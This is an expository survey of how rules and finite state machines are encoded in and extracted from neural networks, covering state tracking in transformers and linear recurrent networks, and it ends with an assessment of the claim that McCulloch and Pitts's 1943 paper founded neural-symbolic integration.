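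Another approach is to handle the variables before the network receives the data. CILP++, a 2013 extension of CILP, converts facts about related objects into a fixed list of true-or-false features and trains the network on them. A symbolic program matches objects to variables, and the network learns which combinations of features matter.

Recent networks still contain units for AND and OR. In *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (2025), neurons represent logical combinations of their inputs instead of weighted sums, and training determines which inputs each combination includes. Such a classifier can apply one rule to every new example because each example supplies new values for the same inputs, but the rule can refer only to those inputs. For a rule about any number of related objects, somebody still has to write out the cases or have a separate program handle the variables.

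## Finite state machines in trained networks

KBANN and CILP insert rules into a network, train it and then extract rules from it. Researchers have done the same with finite state machines. This is harder because a recurrent network feeds its own output back at every step, so a small error can grow over a long input. Smooth units always produce some error because their output is never exactly 0 or 1.

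### Keeping the states apart

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Stable Encoding of Large Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, showed how to encode any finite state machine in a network of sigmoid units without letting errors build up. Their machines accept or reject strings, like Rabin and Scott's. The network has one unit for each state, one output unit, and one input for each symbol. Each weight multiplies the product of one state unit's value and one input's value. This product has the same function as an AND unit in the hand-built networks.

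For a move from state q to state r on symbol a, the designer sets at most three weights, all of the same size H:

- +H from the pair (q, a) to unit r, to switch it on;
- −H from the same pair to unit q, to switch it off, unless r and q are the same state;
- +H or −H from the pair to the output unit, depending on whether r is an accepting state.

Every unit also has a threshold of H/2.

Whether the network keeps its state depends on H. The simplest case is a unit whose state the machine stays in. If the unit's present output is x, its next output is

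1 / (1 + e^(−H(x − ½)))

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H = 3, starting at 1 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| H = 6, starting at 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| H = 6, starting at 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

Near ½, each step multiplies the distance from ½ by about H/4. If H is below 4, the distance shrinks and every value drifts to ½, so "on" and "off" can no longer be told apart. If H is above 4, values above ½ settle at one fixed level and values below ½ at another, and the curve corrects small errors at every step, however long the input. For H = 6, these levels are about 0.93 and 0.07.

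In a large machine, many states may lead to the same next state on the same symbol. The unit for that next state then receives a little activity from many units that should be off. Eight such units, at 0.07 each, are enough to switch it on by mistake. As with KBANN's OR units, the remedy is a larger weight. For a random machine with 100 states, Omlin and Giles calculated that H = 13.8 would guarantee correct behaviour.

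In practice, a much smaller H was enough. They built networks for random machines with 10, 100 and 1,000 states and tested each on 1,000 strings of 1,000 symbols. The networks made no errors once H exceeded about 6, whatever the number of states, but for some specially constructed machines the necessary weight grew with size. *Stable Encoding of Finite-State Machines in Discrete-Time Recurrent Neural Nets* extends the approach to several common kinds of recurrent network and to any activation function that is continuous, positive, bounded and always increasing.

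These results show what a network can represent. Omlin and Giles stated that they did not claim training would find such weights, but there is some evidence that it can. Manolios and Fanelli (1994), in *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata*, observed that networks trained for long enough can become true finite state machines, because their activity settles into stable patterns. In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020), adding random noise to the units during training had a similar effect. The hidden activity formed compact clusters, and a given symbol always led from a given cluster to the same next cluster.

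### Extracting a machine

If a trained network behaves like a finite state machine, one can try to recover the machine. Extraction by clustering works as follows:

1. Run the network on many strings and record the outputs of all its hidden units after each symbol. Each record is a list of numbers, or vector.
2. Group similar vectors into clusters and treat each cluster as a state.
3. Start from a vector in each cluster, feed in each symbol, and note which cluster the network moves to. This gives a transition table. Note also whether the network accepts or rejects in each cluster.
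4. Merge states that no further input can distinguish.
5. Compare the machine's answers with the network's on new strings.

Suppose that a network accepts strings with an even number of 1s, and that its vectors form three clusters.

| Cluster | Answer | Next after 0 | Next after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (start) | Accept | P | Q |
| Q | Reject | Q | R |
| R | Accept | P | Q |

P and R give the same answer and lead to the same clusters, so they merge, leaving the usual two-state machine. Extra clusters like these are expected. *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (2023) notes that a network built by hand from a machine forms a cluster for each combination of state and symbol, as in Minsky's construction.

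Choosing how finely to divide the vectors is difficult. If one cluster covers two states that behave differently, the table is wrong, and merging cannot fix it. But even halving the range of every hidden unit gives 2⁵⁰ regions for a network with only 50 such units.

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav used L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning a finite state machine from a teacher. The teacher must answer whether a given string belongs to the target language and whether a proposed machine is correct. If the proposed machine is wrong, the teacher must supply a string that the machine misclassifies.

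Running the network shows whether it accepts a given string, but there is no direct way to check whether a proposed machine matches the network on every string, because there are infinitely many. Weiss and colleagues therefore built a second, rougher machine by dividing the network's hidden vectors into regions, and compared it with the machine produced by L*. When the two machines disagreed on a string, the researchers ran the network on it. If the L* machine was wrong, they gave the string to L* as a counterexample. If the rougher machine was wrong, they split one of its regions and compared the machines again. The process ends when the two machines agree, but this does not prove that either matches the network.

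They tested the method on GRU and LSTM networks, two kinds of recurrent network with units that control what the network keeps and discards. They began with the Tomita grammars, seven small languages that researchers had long used for such tests. One consists of all strings of 0s and 1s that do not contain 000. The method recovered the machines for all seven languages in under two seconds each.

The next test used nine random languages over a three-letter alphabet, each requiring a ten-state machine. With extraction limited to 30 seconds, the extracted machines agreed with their networks on at least 99.8 per cent of random strings at each length tested, up to 1,000 symbols. All but one had 10 or 11 states. Dividing every hidden unit's range in half did not produce a complete machine for any of these networks within 1,000 seconds, and the partial machines often had over 60,000 states.

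Weiss and colleagues also trained networks on strings of letters and balanced brackets, nested up to 11 deep. Each machine that L* produced was correct only up to some depth, as any finite state machine must be, and each new counterexample usually raised that depth by one. The table compares their search for counterexamples with a search through random strings, each limited to 400 seconds.

| Network | Search for counterexamples | Agreement with the network on training strings | Greatest depth |
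|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | By regions | 99.98% | 8 |
| GRU | Random strings | 87.12% | 2 |
| LSTM | By regions | 99.98% | 8 |
| LSTM | Random strings | 94.19% | 3 |

These percentages measure how well the machine matches the network, which may itself be wrong. The search by regions found an unbalanced string that the GRU network accepted, although the network had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. Another network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, made no errors on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds the search found that this network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The method could not extract an accurate machine from it in 400 seconds. The last machine it produced had 134 states and did little better than chance, perhaps because no small machine describes what the network had learned.

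Splitting regions requires a vector that holds everything a network retains from one step to the next. Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, have no such vector because they can access the whole input at every step. Researchers studying transformers now mostly measure how well these networks track states on long inputs and examine their internal activity for signs of particular algorithms.

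### Transformers and bounded depth

State tracking means working out the current state of a system from a series of updates, which is what a finite state machine does. Parity, whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, needs two states. Following five objects through a series of rearrangements is harder and needs 120 states, one for each possible order.

A recurrent network has to represent only one move of the machine, which it repeats for each symbol. A transformer passes the whole input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer uses attention to combine information from each position and the ones before it, and processes all positions at the same time. This makes training fast, but if the input has more symbols than the transformer has layers, the transformer cannot use a separate layer for each move.

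Kleene's loop-free networks could respond only to a fixed number of recent inputs. Transformers also lack loops, but their attention can reach any number of earlier positions. Liu, Ash and colleagues proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) that a transformer can run any finite state machine on T symbols with a number of layers proportional to log T. The transformer combines the transitions for successive symbols before computing the machine's state.

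In the earlier two-state example, b switches the state and a leaves it unchanged. For the word abba, one layer can compute that ab switches the state and that ba does too. The next layer combines these two switches into no change, so the machine ends in the state where it started. Each layer doubles the number of symbols covered, so seven layers are enough for 100 symbols and 16 for 64,000.

A network can simulate some machines with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. For parity, attention can count the 1s in one layer, and ordinary units can then check whether the count is odd. Liu and colleagues proved that this is possible for every "solvable" machine, roughly one that can be built from counters that wrap round, like parity, and memories that can be reset, like a turnstile. The proof allows the number of units to grow with the length of the input, because telling odd counts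 from even ones takes more units as the counts get larger.

The machine for five objects is not solvable, so a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot run it on inputs of every length unless two classes of problem, TC⁰ and NC¹, are the same. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of threshold units can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of units polynomial in the input's length. NC¹ contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve when the number of layers grows at most logarithmically with the input's length. Most researchers believe that the classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

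Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers to simulate 19 finite state machines on sequences of 100 symbols. For every machine, the best of 20 training runs was over 99 per cent accurate on new sequences of the same length. This included the machine for five objects, which is consistent with the proof because the proof only rules out success across all lengths. On longer sequences, the transformers' accuracy fell sharply, while LSTM networks remained perfectly accurate. For parity, the transformers also failed on sequences of familiar length with an unusual number of 1s, which suggests that they had learned to count but not how to handle unfamiliar counts.

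Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, examined the internal activity of transformers trained to track three or five objects through 100 rearrangements. Their methods included training a simple classifier, or probe, to read the state from each layer's activity, and activation patching. For the patching, they ran the model on a sequence and on a copy with the first rearrangement changed, then replaced part of the activity in the second run with activity from the first. If this restored the original answer, that part had carried the necessary information.

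The results fitted two algorithms. Some models seemed to combine rearrangements in groups that doubled in size from layer to layer, as in Liu and colleagues' proof. Others seemed to work out first whether the number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then to identify the correct order among the rest by a similar grouping. Li and colleagues found no evidence that any model followed the states one by one. Models that differed only in the order of their training data sometimes learned different algorithms. Both kinds of model were accurate up to roughly the training length and then failed abruptly, though the first kind usually stayed accurate on longer sequences than the second. These tests can exclude an algorithm, but a model whose results fit one may still work in some other way.

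A transformer can form a kind of loop by outputting each state and reading it back as input before computing the next. When Liu and colleagues trained transformers to do this and to favour recent symbols, the models stayed accurate on longer sequences.

### Linear recurrent networks

An LSTM tracks states well but is slow to train, because each step has to wait for the one before. Linear recurrent networks, such as Mamba and DeltaNet, restrict how the state changes so that a computer can process many steps at once. In the simplest case, the state is one number h, and each input x updates it by

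h(t) = a(x) · h(t−1) + b(x)

For parity, let a(1) = −1 and b(1) = 1, so that each 1 in the input replaces h with 1 − h. Let a(0) = 1 and b(0) = 0, so that a 0 leaves h unchanged. If h starts at 0, the input 1101 gives it the successive values 1, 0, 0, 1.

The standard versions of these networks did not allow a to be negative. During a long run of 1s, h therefore moves in only one direction, either growing without limit or settling down, so it cannot keep alternating between two values. In *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) proved a similar result for states that are vectors or matrices. In this case a matrix replaces a, and its eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches or reverses certain directions) cannot all be positive or zero if the state is to keep alternating.

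They changed Mamba and DeltaNet to allow eigenvalues from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, without adding any computation. They trained the networks on sequences of 3 to 40 symbols and tested them on ones of 40 to 256. Each score in the table is the best of three runs, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Network | Parity | Modular arithmetic without brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.022 | 0.031 |
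| Mamba, 0 to 1 | 0.000 | 0.095 |
| Mamba, −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.241 |
| DeltaNet, 0 to 1 | 0.017 | 0.314 |
| DeltaNet, −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.971 |

DeltaNet gains more on arithmetic because its matrices can mix the components of the state, whereas Mamba's only rescale each one. With an eigenvalue of −1, one DeltaNet update can turn (u, v) into (v, u). A single layer can therefore track five objects through any series of swaps, and in the experiments it learned to do so. Rearranging five objects can take four swaps. When each input could be any rearrangement, every network failed before length 30, even though the training sequences had 32 steps. Presenting each rearrangement as four symbols helped, and a five-layer DeltaNet then stayed accurate for about 50 rearrangements.

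Grazzi and colleagues also proved that networks of this general type can run every finite state machine if each update combines enough such exchanges. In the worst case, the number of layers in their construction grows exponentially with the number of states.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) points out that the proof of the limit on networks without negative eigenvalues assumes exact multiplication. With a suitable rounding rule, a DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues can compute whether the length of a string is even.

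Linear RNNs are also limited in tracking uncertain states. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) tests networks on records of Python sessions that rearrange variables and only occasionally reveal their values. DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues learned the task, while transformers failed even when the records revealed values often. But if the rearrangements are random, the network has to track a probability for each state and rescale these probabilities whenever the record reveals a value. Rescaling is not a linear operation, and without it the probabilities can shrink exponentially until they are too small for the computer to represent.

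### What training finds

A transformer that has seen enough examples of every length might not need to generalise to longer ones. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) used more than 200,000 training runs to measure how many examples that would take. The task was to add a series of numbers modulo m, keeping only the remainder after division by m. Given only the final answers, six-layer transformers learned the task for very small m and short sequences. Single-layer recurrent networks learned harder versions from far fewer examples.

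Intermediate answers helped both transformers and recurrent networks, but in different forms. With m = 5 and a maximum length of 20, a transformer needed about 1,700 examples if it wrote out all the partial sums after reading the whole input, but about two million if it had to give each partial sum as each number arrived. Recurrent networks did better with the second format, in which each answer is simply their current state. They could also use what they learned at one length to improve at others, whereas transformers seemed to learn a separate solution for each length.

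One proposed compromise is to apply the same transformer layers repeatedly. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) reports that this improved accuracy on longer sequences, while making an ordinary transformer larger did not. On much longer sequences, accuracy still approached chance. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) argues that a model with repeated layers still cannot track state indefinitely, because information moves through a limited number of layers.

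*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark* compares architectures on StateBench, a set of tasks in which a program changes the values of several variables. Each network had 275 million parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights). The networks trained on programs with 8 to 256 assignments and were tested on programs with up to 64,000. The recurrent networks were Gated DeltaNets, a newer version of DeltaNet.

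| Assignments | Transformers | Gated DeltaNet, no negative eigenvalues | Gated DeltaNet, negative eigenvalues allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constants, such as "let x = 4" | Failed on long sequences | Succeeded at all lengths | Succeeded at all lengths |
| New values, such as "x = 2" | Failed on long sequences | Succeeded at all lengths | Succeeded at all lengths |
| Increments, such as "x = x + 5" | Failed on long sequences | Succeeded at all lengths | Succeeded at all lengths |
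| Swaps of two variables | Did not fully learn even the training lengths | Failed just beyond the training lengths | Succeeded up to about ten times the training lengths |

In theory, a Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues can track swaps at any length, so the failure in the last column comes from training. The transformers' failure on increments is similar, since the same paper proves that an idealised transformer with a fixed number of layers can run every solvable machine if the precision of its numbers grows slowly with the length of the input. For swaps among five or more variables, a transformer with a fixed number of layers probably cannot handle every input length, but this does not explain why the transformers had trouble at the lengths they trained on.

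Language models trained on ordinary text did worse than networks trained for the task. Olmo-3-Hybrid, a seven-billion-parameter model, combines transformer layers with Gated DeltaNet layers that allow negative eigenvalues. It can therefore represent swap tracking, but it scored no better than chance at any length. Its accuracy on new values was only about 90 per cent. Models often did much worse when the same assignments were worded as changes to spreadsheet cells.

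The four most recent models in the comparison, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, did well on constants and new values. Their performance on increments and swaps fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words). These are reasoning models, which can write out intermediate steps, so the fixed number of layers alone does not explain the failure.

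## Why 1943 is called the start of neural-symbolic work

Researchers who build rules and finite state machines into networks often trace their subject back to McCulloch and Pitts. Bader and Hitzler do so most explicitly in their 2005 survey, where they write that the arrival of automata theory and artificial neural networks "marked also the advent of neural-symbolic integration". They name the 1943 paper and credit it with showing that every finite state machine has a network of threshold units with the same input-output behaviour, and vice versa.

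Twelve years later, Besold and colleagues made a narrower claim, which does not mention finite state machines. They call the beginning of connectionism, the approach that explains or imitates the mind with networks of simple units, "arguably the first neural-symbolic system for Boolean logic". Boolean logic is the logic of AND, OR and NOT, so they almost certainly mean the 1943 networks. Bader and Hitzler co-wrote both surveys, so the two are not independent evidence. Besold and colleagues also write that the methods of neural-symbolic integration have been fruitful "for more than two decades now", which dates regular work in the field to the mid-1990s or a little earlier.

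Histories of several other fields begin with the same paper. Cowan (1990), in *Neural Networks: The Early Days*, dates the modern era of neural network research from it. Abraham reports that historians and scientists treat it as a landmark in cybernetics, which looked for common principles in animals and machines, and as fundamental to cognitive science and artificial intelligence. Cowan, following the mathematician Seymour Papert, also considers 1943 notable for two other publications: a book on explanation by Kenneth Craik, and a paper on purposeful behaviour by Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow. Papert thought that all three works were attempts to find the laws of mind among the laws of information rather than those of energy or matter. These accounts are not enough to show that neural-symbolic work began in 1943.

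### The attribution and the record

| Later attribution | What the 1943 paper contains | Who proved it |
|---|---|---|
| Networks can process propositional logic | Sound theorems in both directions for networks without loops, limited to formulas that are false when all their parts are false | McCulloch and Pitts |
| Every network is a finite state machine | A remark about states, and a general solution with a mistake in it | Kleene, 1951 |
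| Every finite state machine has an equivalent network | An unproved claim about Turing machines that depends on it | Kleene, 1951, with a direct construction by Minsky in 1967 |

The 1943 paper does not use the terms "finite automaton" or "finite state machine". Bader and Hitzler illustrate the result with a Moore machine, which Edward Moore first described in 1956.

In their last section, McCulloch and Pitts nearly define a finite state machine. They write that the stimulation of the inputs and the activity of every neuron at one time together determine the network's state, and that anyone who knows the connections can then compute the next state. The number of states is finite because the network has finitely many neurons, each either on or off. But McCulloch and Pitts use the remark to discuss causality and knowledge, and do not count the states or consider which machines a network can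 imitate. They also make a small error by including the current inputs in the state. The next inputs come from outside the network, so the present state cannot fully determine the next one. The later definition avoids this by keeping the input separate from the state.

Bader and Hitzler attribute the equivalence to the ease of encoding logical connectives in threshold units. This fairly summarizes the modern proof, which needs only AND units, OR units and a loop. McCulloch and Pitts had all of these parts but did not combine them into a general method. Kleene proved the result eight years later, by a longer route.

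Cowan writes that McCulloch-Pitts networks "are finite state automata", which is true and has been known since Kleene, but readers can easily mistake it for a statement about what the 1943 paper proved. This helps explain how the credit moved from Kleene to McCulloch and Pitts. Piccinini more carefully credits McCulloch and Pitts with a formalism whose refinement and generalisation led to the notion of finite automata. Bader and Hitzler cite Kleene, but only for the easier direction, from a network to a finite state machine.

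The mistake weakens their argument less than one might expect, because the 1994 network for logic programs needs only AND units, OR units and a connection back to the input. It doesn't depend on any theorem about finite state machines. One can therefore still date the field to 1943 by relying on the paper's treatment of logic instead of the equivalence, as Besold and colleagues do.

### What the paper shares with later systems

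Besold and colleagues distinguish three products of neural-symbolic research: a neural implementation of a logic, a logical description of a neural system, and a hybrid system that combines learning with symbolic methods. McCulloch and Pitts supplied the first two for networks without loops. They showed how to construct a network from a formula (Theorem II) and how to derive a formula from a network (Theorem I). They knew they had a method for both, and at the end of the paper they offered mathematical biology "a tool for rigorous symbolic treatment of known nets" and an easy way to construct hypothetical ones.

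The paper also fits the scope of Bader and Hitzler's survey, which covers systems in which symbolic processing emerges from neural structures and processes. A network of on-off neurons that computes "x₁ and not x₂" is such a system.

McCulloch and Pitts carried out three of the four steps in KBANN's cycle when they translated symbolic knowledge into a network, calculated what the network does, and recovered formulas from its connections. Their recovery of formulas is exact, whereas rules extracted from a trained network are usually approximate. They did not carry out the remaining step, training on examples.

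The 1990s systems also reused the old construction knowingly. Bader and Hitzler describe the 1994 network as close in spirit to the 1943 paper, and Towell and Shavlik credited McCulloch and Pitts and Kleene with the translation of rules into units. Knowing reuse is better evidence of a connection than a resemblance noticed afterwards. But by the 1990s textbooks on logic circuits explained how to build a formula from AND and OR elements, so these systems were partly drawing on a technique that had long been widely known.

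Claude Shannon had already translated between logic and networks of on-off elements in 1938, using electrical switches. If such translation were enough to found neural-symbolic integration, his work would qualify equally well. The argument for 1943 therefore depends on McCulloch and Pitts having called their elements neurons and derived their properties, however roughly, from physiology.

### What was missing in 1943

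McCulloch wanted to explain the mind, whereas neural-symbolic researchers want to combine learning from data with explicit reasoning because each might make up for the other's weaknesses. In May 1943 he told a meeting of psychiatrists in Illinois that medicine had split into people who talked about ideas and intentions and people who talked about matter and energy, and that work then in progress would bridge the gap. Piccinini reads the 1943 paper as McCulloch's attempt to keep that promise.

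Integration also requires two things to integrate, and in 1943 there were no computer programs that reasoned with symbols and no artificial networks that learned from examples. Bader and Hitzler's diagram of the field shows a symbolic system that feeds knowledge into a network and receives knowledge back after training. In the 1943 paper, only the logician who writes the formulas fills the role of the symbolic system. McCulloch and Pitts saw no division between neural activity and logic to overcome, since they held that the activity of a neuron is "inherently propositional".

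McCulloch and Pitts's networks do not learn by changing their connections. Kvasnička and Pospíchal call this a substantial limitation and describe such networks as "incapable of learning". Theorem VII lets a fixed network imitate one simple kind of learning, but somebody has to design the imitation in advance. McCulloch and Pitts regarded changes to a network's structure mainly as a threat to knowledge. They wrote that if the net is altered, no theory or observation keeps even "its old defective reference to the facts", and they gave hallucinations, delusions and confusion as examples. Piccinini explains that this follows from their theory because what a person can infer from a network's present activity depends on its connections, so an unnoticed change makes the inference unreliable. KBANN and CILP, by contrast, correct a network's knowledge by changing its connections.

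Besold and colleagues partly support both sides. They hold that representation comes before learning, which favours a paper about representation. But they also write that neural-symbolic networks are "efficient computational models, not representational tools", and they count learning algorithms and fault tolerance as crucial parts of the subject.

There is also a 47-year gap between the 1943 paper and the next of the four works that Bader and Hitzler describe as the foundation of most recent research. That next work is Jordan Pollack's recursive autoassociative memory (1990), a network that learns to compress a branching structure into a fixed-length list of numbers. SHRUTI followed in 1993 and the network for logic programs in 1994. Bader and Hitzler acknowledge that the topic received little attention for decades. They explain that artificial intelligence at first concentrated on purely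 symbolic methods, and that learning in networks became practical only with backpropagation in the 1980s. Combining symbolic and neural methods drew more attention once the limits of purely neural methods were apparent.

A field can have its origin in 1943 even if a long gap followed, because later researchers can pick up an old idea. But the gap means that the field did not grow steadily from that date. According to Bader and Hitzler, the problem that gave the field its purpose did not exist until networks could learn well enough for people to be dissatisfied with them.

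### Fitch and the missing calculus

In his review of the paper, Frederic Fitch complained that its "calculus" has no deductive system, that is, no rules for deriving one formula from another. His complaint raises a question about how symbolic the 1943 work was. Fitch was well placed to judge, because he had presented the deductive theory of *Principia Mathematica* at a Yale seminar that McCulloch attended, and McCulloch had urged him to work on the logic of neural nets.

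McCulloch and Pitts used ordinary logic from books for their derivations. The paper's reference list has only three entries, all works of logic: one by Carnap, one by David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann, and one by Whitehead and Russell.

From "if p then q" and "if q then r", a deductive system can derive a new rule, "if p then r". Suppose that in a network, unit p excites unit q and unit q excites unit r. When p fires, r fires two steps later, so the network behaves as the new rule requires. But no unit stands for the rule, and the network cannot add a connection from p to r. It can only apply the rules that its designer has built in. Someone who studies the network can derive "if p then r" on paper, using the substitutions of Theorem I.

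The 1943 networks derive facts and never rules, which separates them from programs that prove theorems. The network for logic programs also derives only facts, but it comes with a theory of what its results mean, which the 1943 paper lacks. If a program without negation starts with no facts, the network settles in a state that is exactly the set of facts that follow from the rules. McCulloch had a similar idea in mind when he wrote in a 1942 letter that outgoing impulses are related to incoming ones "as logical consequences are related to logical antecedents", but the paper never turns this into a theorem about inference.

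### From logical form to meaning

McCulloch believed that the match between firing patterns and logical formulas extended to meaning. In a letter of February 1943, he wrote that neuronal activity is related to the outside world as a proposition is to what it proposes. On this view, a firing neuron has a content, and the person it belongs to has an idea with that content.

Piccinini objects that the conclusion does not follow, because a formula can describe the causes of a neuron's firing without the firing being about those causes. He adds that McCulloch never asked how mental states come to have content, a question that writers on computational theories of mind began to discuss explicitly only in the late 1960s.

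Something outside a unit has to determine what its activity means. For example, a unit that fires only when both of its inputs are active might be connected to a smoke detector and a heat detector in one building, and to two keys in the lock of a safe in another. The unit and its formula are the same, but firing means "there is a fire" in the first building and "both keys have turned" in the second. Even the connective that the unit computes depends on the interpretation. It computes AND if firing stands for "true", but OR if silence does, because the unit is silent whenever at least one input is silent.

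In neural-symbolic systems, the designer decides what each unit represents. Towell and Shavlik, for example, assigned a statement to each unit in KBANN and checked after training whether the units still represented those statements. They didn't need the theory that a neuron's firing is itself a proposition. The field thus inherited from the 1943 paper the use of formulas to describe and build networks. The claim in the paper's title, that ideas are immanent in nervous activity, played no part in the constructions of the 1990s.

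### Does the equivalence unite two approaches to the mind?

Kvasnička and Pospíchal infer from the equivalence of threshold networks and finite state machines that symbolic approaches to the human mind are equivalent to what they call "subsymbolic" approaches, which explain thought by networks of simple units. This inference uses the finite state machine to represent the symbolic approach and the threshold network to represent the subsymbolic one, but neither represents its approach well.

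Kvasnička and Pospíchal themselves say that the symbolic approach assumes that the mind has a language of thought and transforms symbols by rules of syntax. These rules depend on the parts of an expression, so a program that can represent "the dog chased the cat" can represent "the cat chased the dog" by rearranging the same parts. A finite state machine might have a state for each of these thoughts, but a state is only an entry in a table, with no parts to rearrange. One can describe a symbolic program with a fixed amount of memory as an enormous finite state machine, but this description leaves out the structure that the symbolic approach uses in its explanations.

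The theorem, however, covers networks with fixed connections, while learning is central to most subsymbolic theories. Two units that compute the same function can compute different functions after the same training. Suppose one unit has weights of 1 and 1 and a threshold of 1.5, and another has weights of 10 and 10 and a threshold of 15. Both compute AND. If training adds 0.6 to the first weight of each, the first unit fires whenever its first input is active, while the second still computes AND.

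People make a similar mistake about programming languages. Petters and Jung (2024), in *We should only look for the Computational Mind beyond the scope …*, accept that all programming languages can implement the same computable functions, but argue that this does not make the languages equivalent. Theories of mind can also differ in important ways, even if each could in principle reproduce the behaviour that the other describes.

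Later in their paper, Kvasnička and Pospíchal present a more plausible view. They compare the study of the mind with the study of surface tension in water. Quantum mechanics could in principle explain surface tension, but the calculation would be extremely difficult, whereas thermodynamics quickly gives a usable formula. Similarly, they recommend symbolic methods for problem solving and language, and neural methods for early stages of perception. On this view, the two approaches describe one system at different levels and are useful for different purposes. This is a reason to connect them, but it is a weaker claim than the equivalence they assert in their abstract.

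Besold and colleagues say, more cautiously, that symbolic and neural models seem formally equivalent "in a very basic sense", and that almost all such results establish only that a counterpart exists. There are methods for constructing a threshold network from a finite state machine, and the reverse. But for a trained network with continuous-valued units, finding a symbolic counterpart that people can use remains a research problem.

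### Computers and automata

The paper influenced the design of computers much sooner than it influenced neural-symbolic work. On 30 June 1945, eighteen months after the paper appeared, von Neumann's *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC* (1945) set out the plan of an electronic computer that the University of Pennsylvania was developing for the US Army. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, the report's only citation is to McCulloch and Pitts. Piccinini writes that von Neumann acknowledged them as the source of his notation.

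The notation let von Neumann describe what each part of the computer had to do as a network of idealised neurons, and leave the choice of components until later. Kvasnička and Pospíchal recount his observation that telegraph relays or vacuum tubes can imitate these simplified neurons. Turing cited von Neumann's report in his own computer design of 1945, and Piccinini adds, citing Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges, that Turing was using its notation for logical networks in 1946.

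Von Neumann mainly needed the sound, loop-free part of the paper. Engineers now call its basic elements logic gates and no longer describe them as neurons. Automata theory also stopped referring to neurons. Kleene began with nerve nets in 1951, and by 1959 Rabin and Scott could define a finite automaton without mentioning any components.

Neuroscientists made little use of the paper, though it addressed their field. Piccinini suggests that physiologists ignored the theory because it offered no predictions they could test experimentally. Even McCulloch and Pitts did not use it directly in their later experimental work. Many researchers who wanted mathematical models of neurons returned to differential equations of the kind Rashevsky had used.

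### A common ancestor

Piccinini reports that the philosopher Margaret Boden regards the paper as the common origin of classical artificial intelligence, which programs computers to manipulate symbols, and connectionist artificial intelligence, which uses networks. In *The Genesis of Modern Computing and AI*, Olshausen and Hillar contrast digital computers, which carry out logical operations under a central clock, with neural networks, which multiply and threshold many values in parallel, but similarly trace both back to 1943.

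Abraham identifies two key elements in the 1943 paper, a logical description of activity and a connected network of idealised neurons. This helps to explain how the paper could lead to such different approaches. Classical artificial intelligence kept the logical description and could do without the neurons, while connectionism kept the network. McCulloch and Pitts could not build a network without an explicit logical description of the behaviour it was meant to produce. As Abraham notes, a connectionist model needs no such description, because its behaviour depends on the pattern of connections.

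The paper is therefore a more obvious ancestor of digital computers than of today's trained networks. McCulloch himself disliked the line of work that led to trained networks. Piccinini's blog post *Did McCulloch and Pitts 1943 Offer a Theory of Cognition* describes him as hostile to the perceptrons of Frank Rosenblatt, the psychologist who built networks that learned associations and who brought the word "connectionism" into the modern literature. According to Piccinini, McCulloch was a connectionist if the word means explaining things by networks of simple units, a sense in which a digital computer is also a connectionist system. But he opposed connectionism in the sense of explaining things by learned associations between neurons.

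If both traditions descend from the 1943 paper, as Boden holds, then it came before their separation, and the neural-symbolic researchers of the 1990s were reuniting them. That makes the paper an ancestor of neural-symbolic integration, which is a weaker claim than Bader and Hitzler's but easier to defend. It also fits what happened to the paper's other descendants. Logic design and automata theory dropped the neurons and connectionism dropped the explicit logic, while neural-symbolic systems such as KBANN use both.

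### How much of the paper was about computing?

Piccinini presents the 1943 paper as the first theory of mind and brain to use Turing's mathematical notion of computation. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa disagrees about the role of computation in it. He examined what McCulloch wrote and said in roughly the decade after 1943, and concluded that Turing's notion mattered less to McCulloch than later accounts suggest. In *Warren McCulloch's Turn to Cybernetics* (2012), Aizawa writes that Pitts brought mathematical clarity and rigour to ideas McCulloch already had, including the psychon and circular causality.

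Several pieces of evidence favour Aizawa's view. Only one short paragraph of the paper concerns computing. It names Turing's machine, but the paper's reference list includes nothing by Turing. The letters of 1942 and 1943 that Piccinini quotes are about propositions, ideas and knowledge. McCulloch's strongest statements against Aizawa's view date from 1948, when he said that Turing's paper had led him in the right direction and that he and Pitts had been "treating the brain as a Turing machine". By then von Neumann had applied their work to computers, which may have influenced McCulloch's memory.

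In a blog post, *Aizawa on Turing-Equivalent Computation and Cognitive Science*, Piccinini says Aizawa is persuasive that computability probably played only a minor role in McCulloch's thinking when he wrote the paper. Piccinini still maintains that the connection between the networks and Turing's theory was important in the later history of cybernetics and cognitive science. Aizawa replied in the comments that he had not estimated that later importance. The two positions are compatible because what McCulloch had in mind is a separate question from how readers later used the paper.

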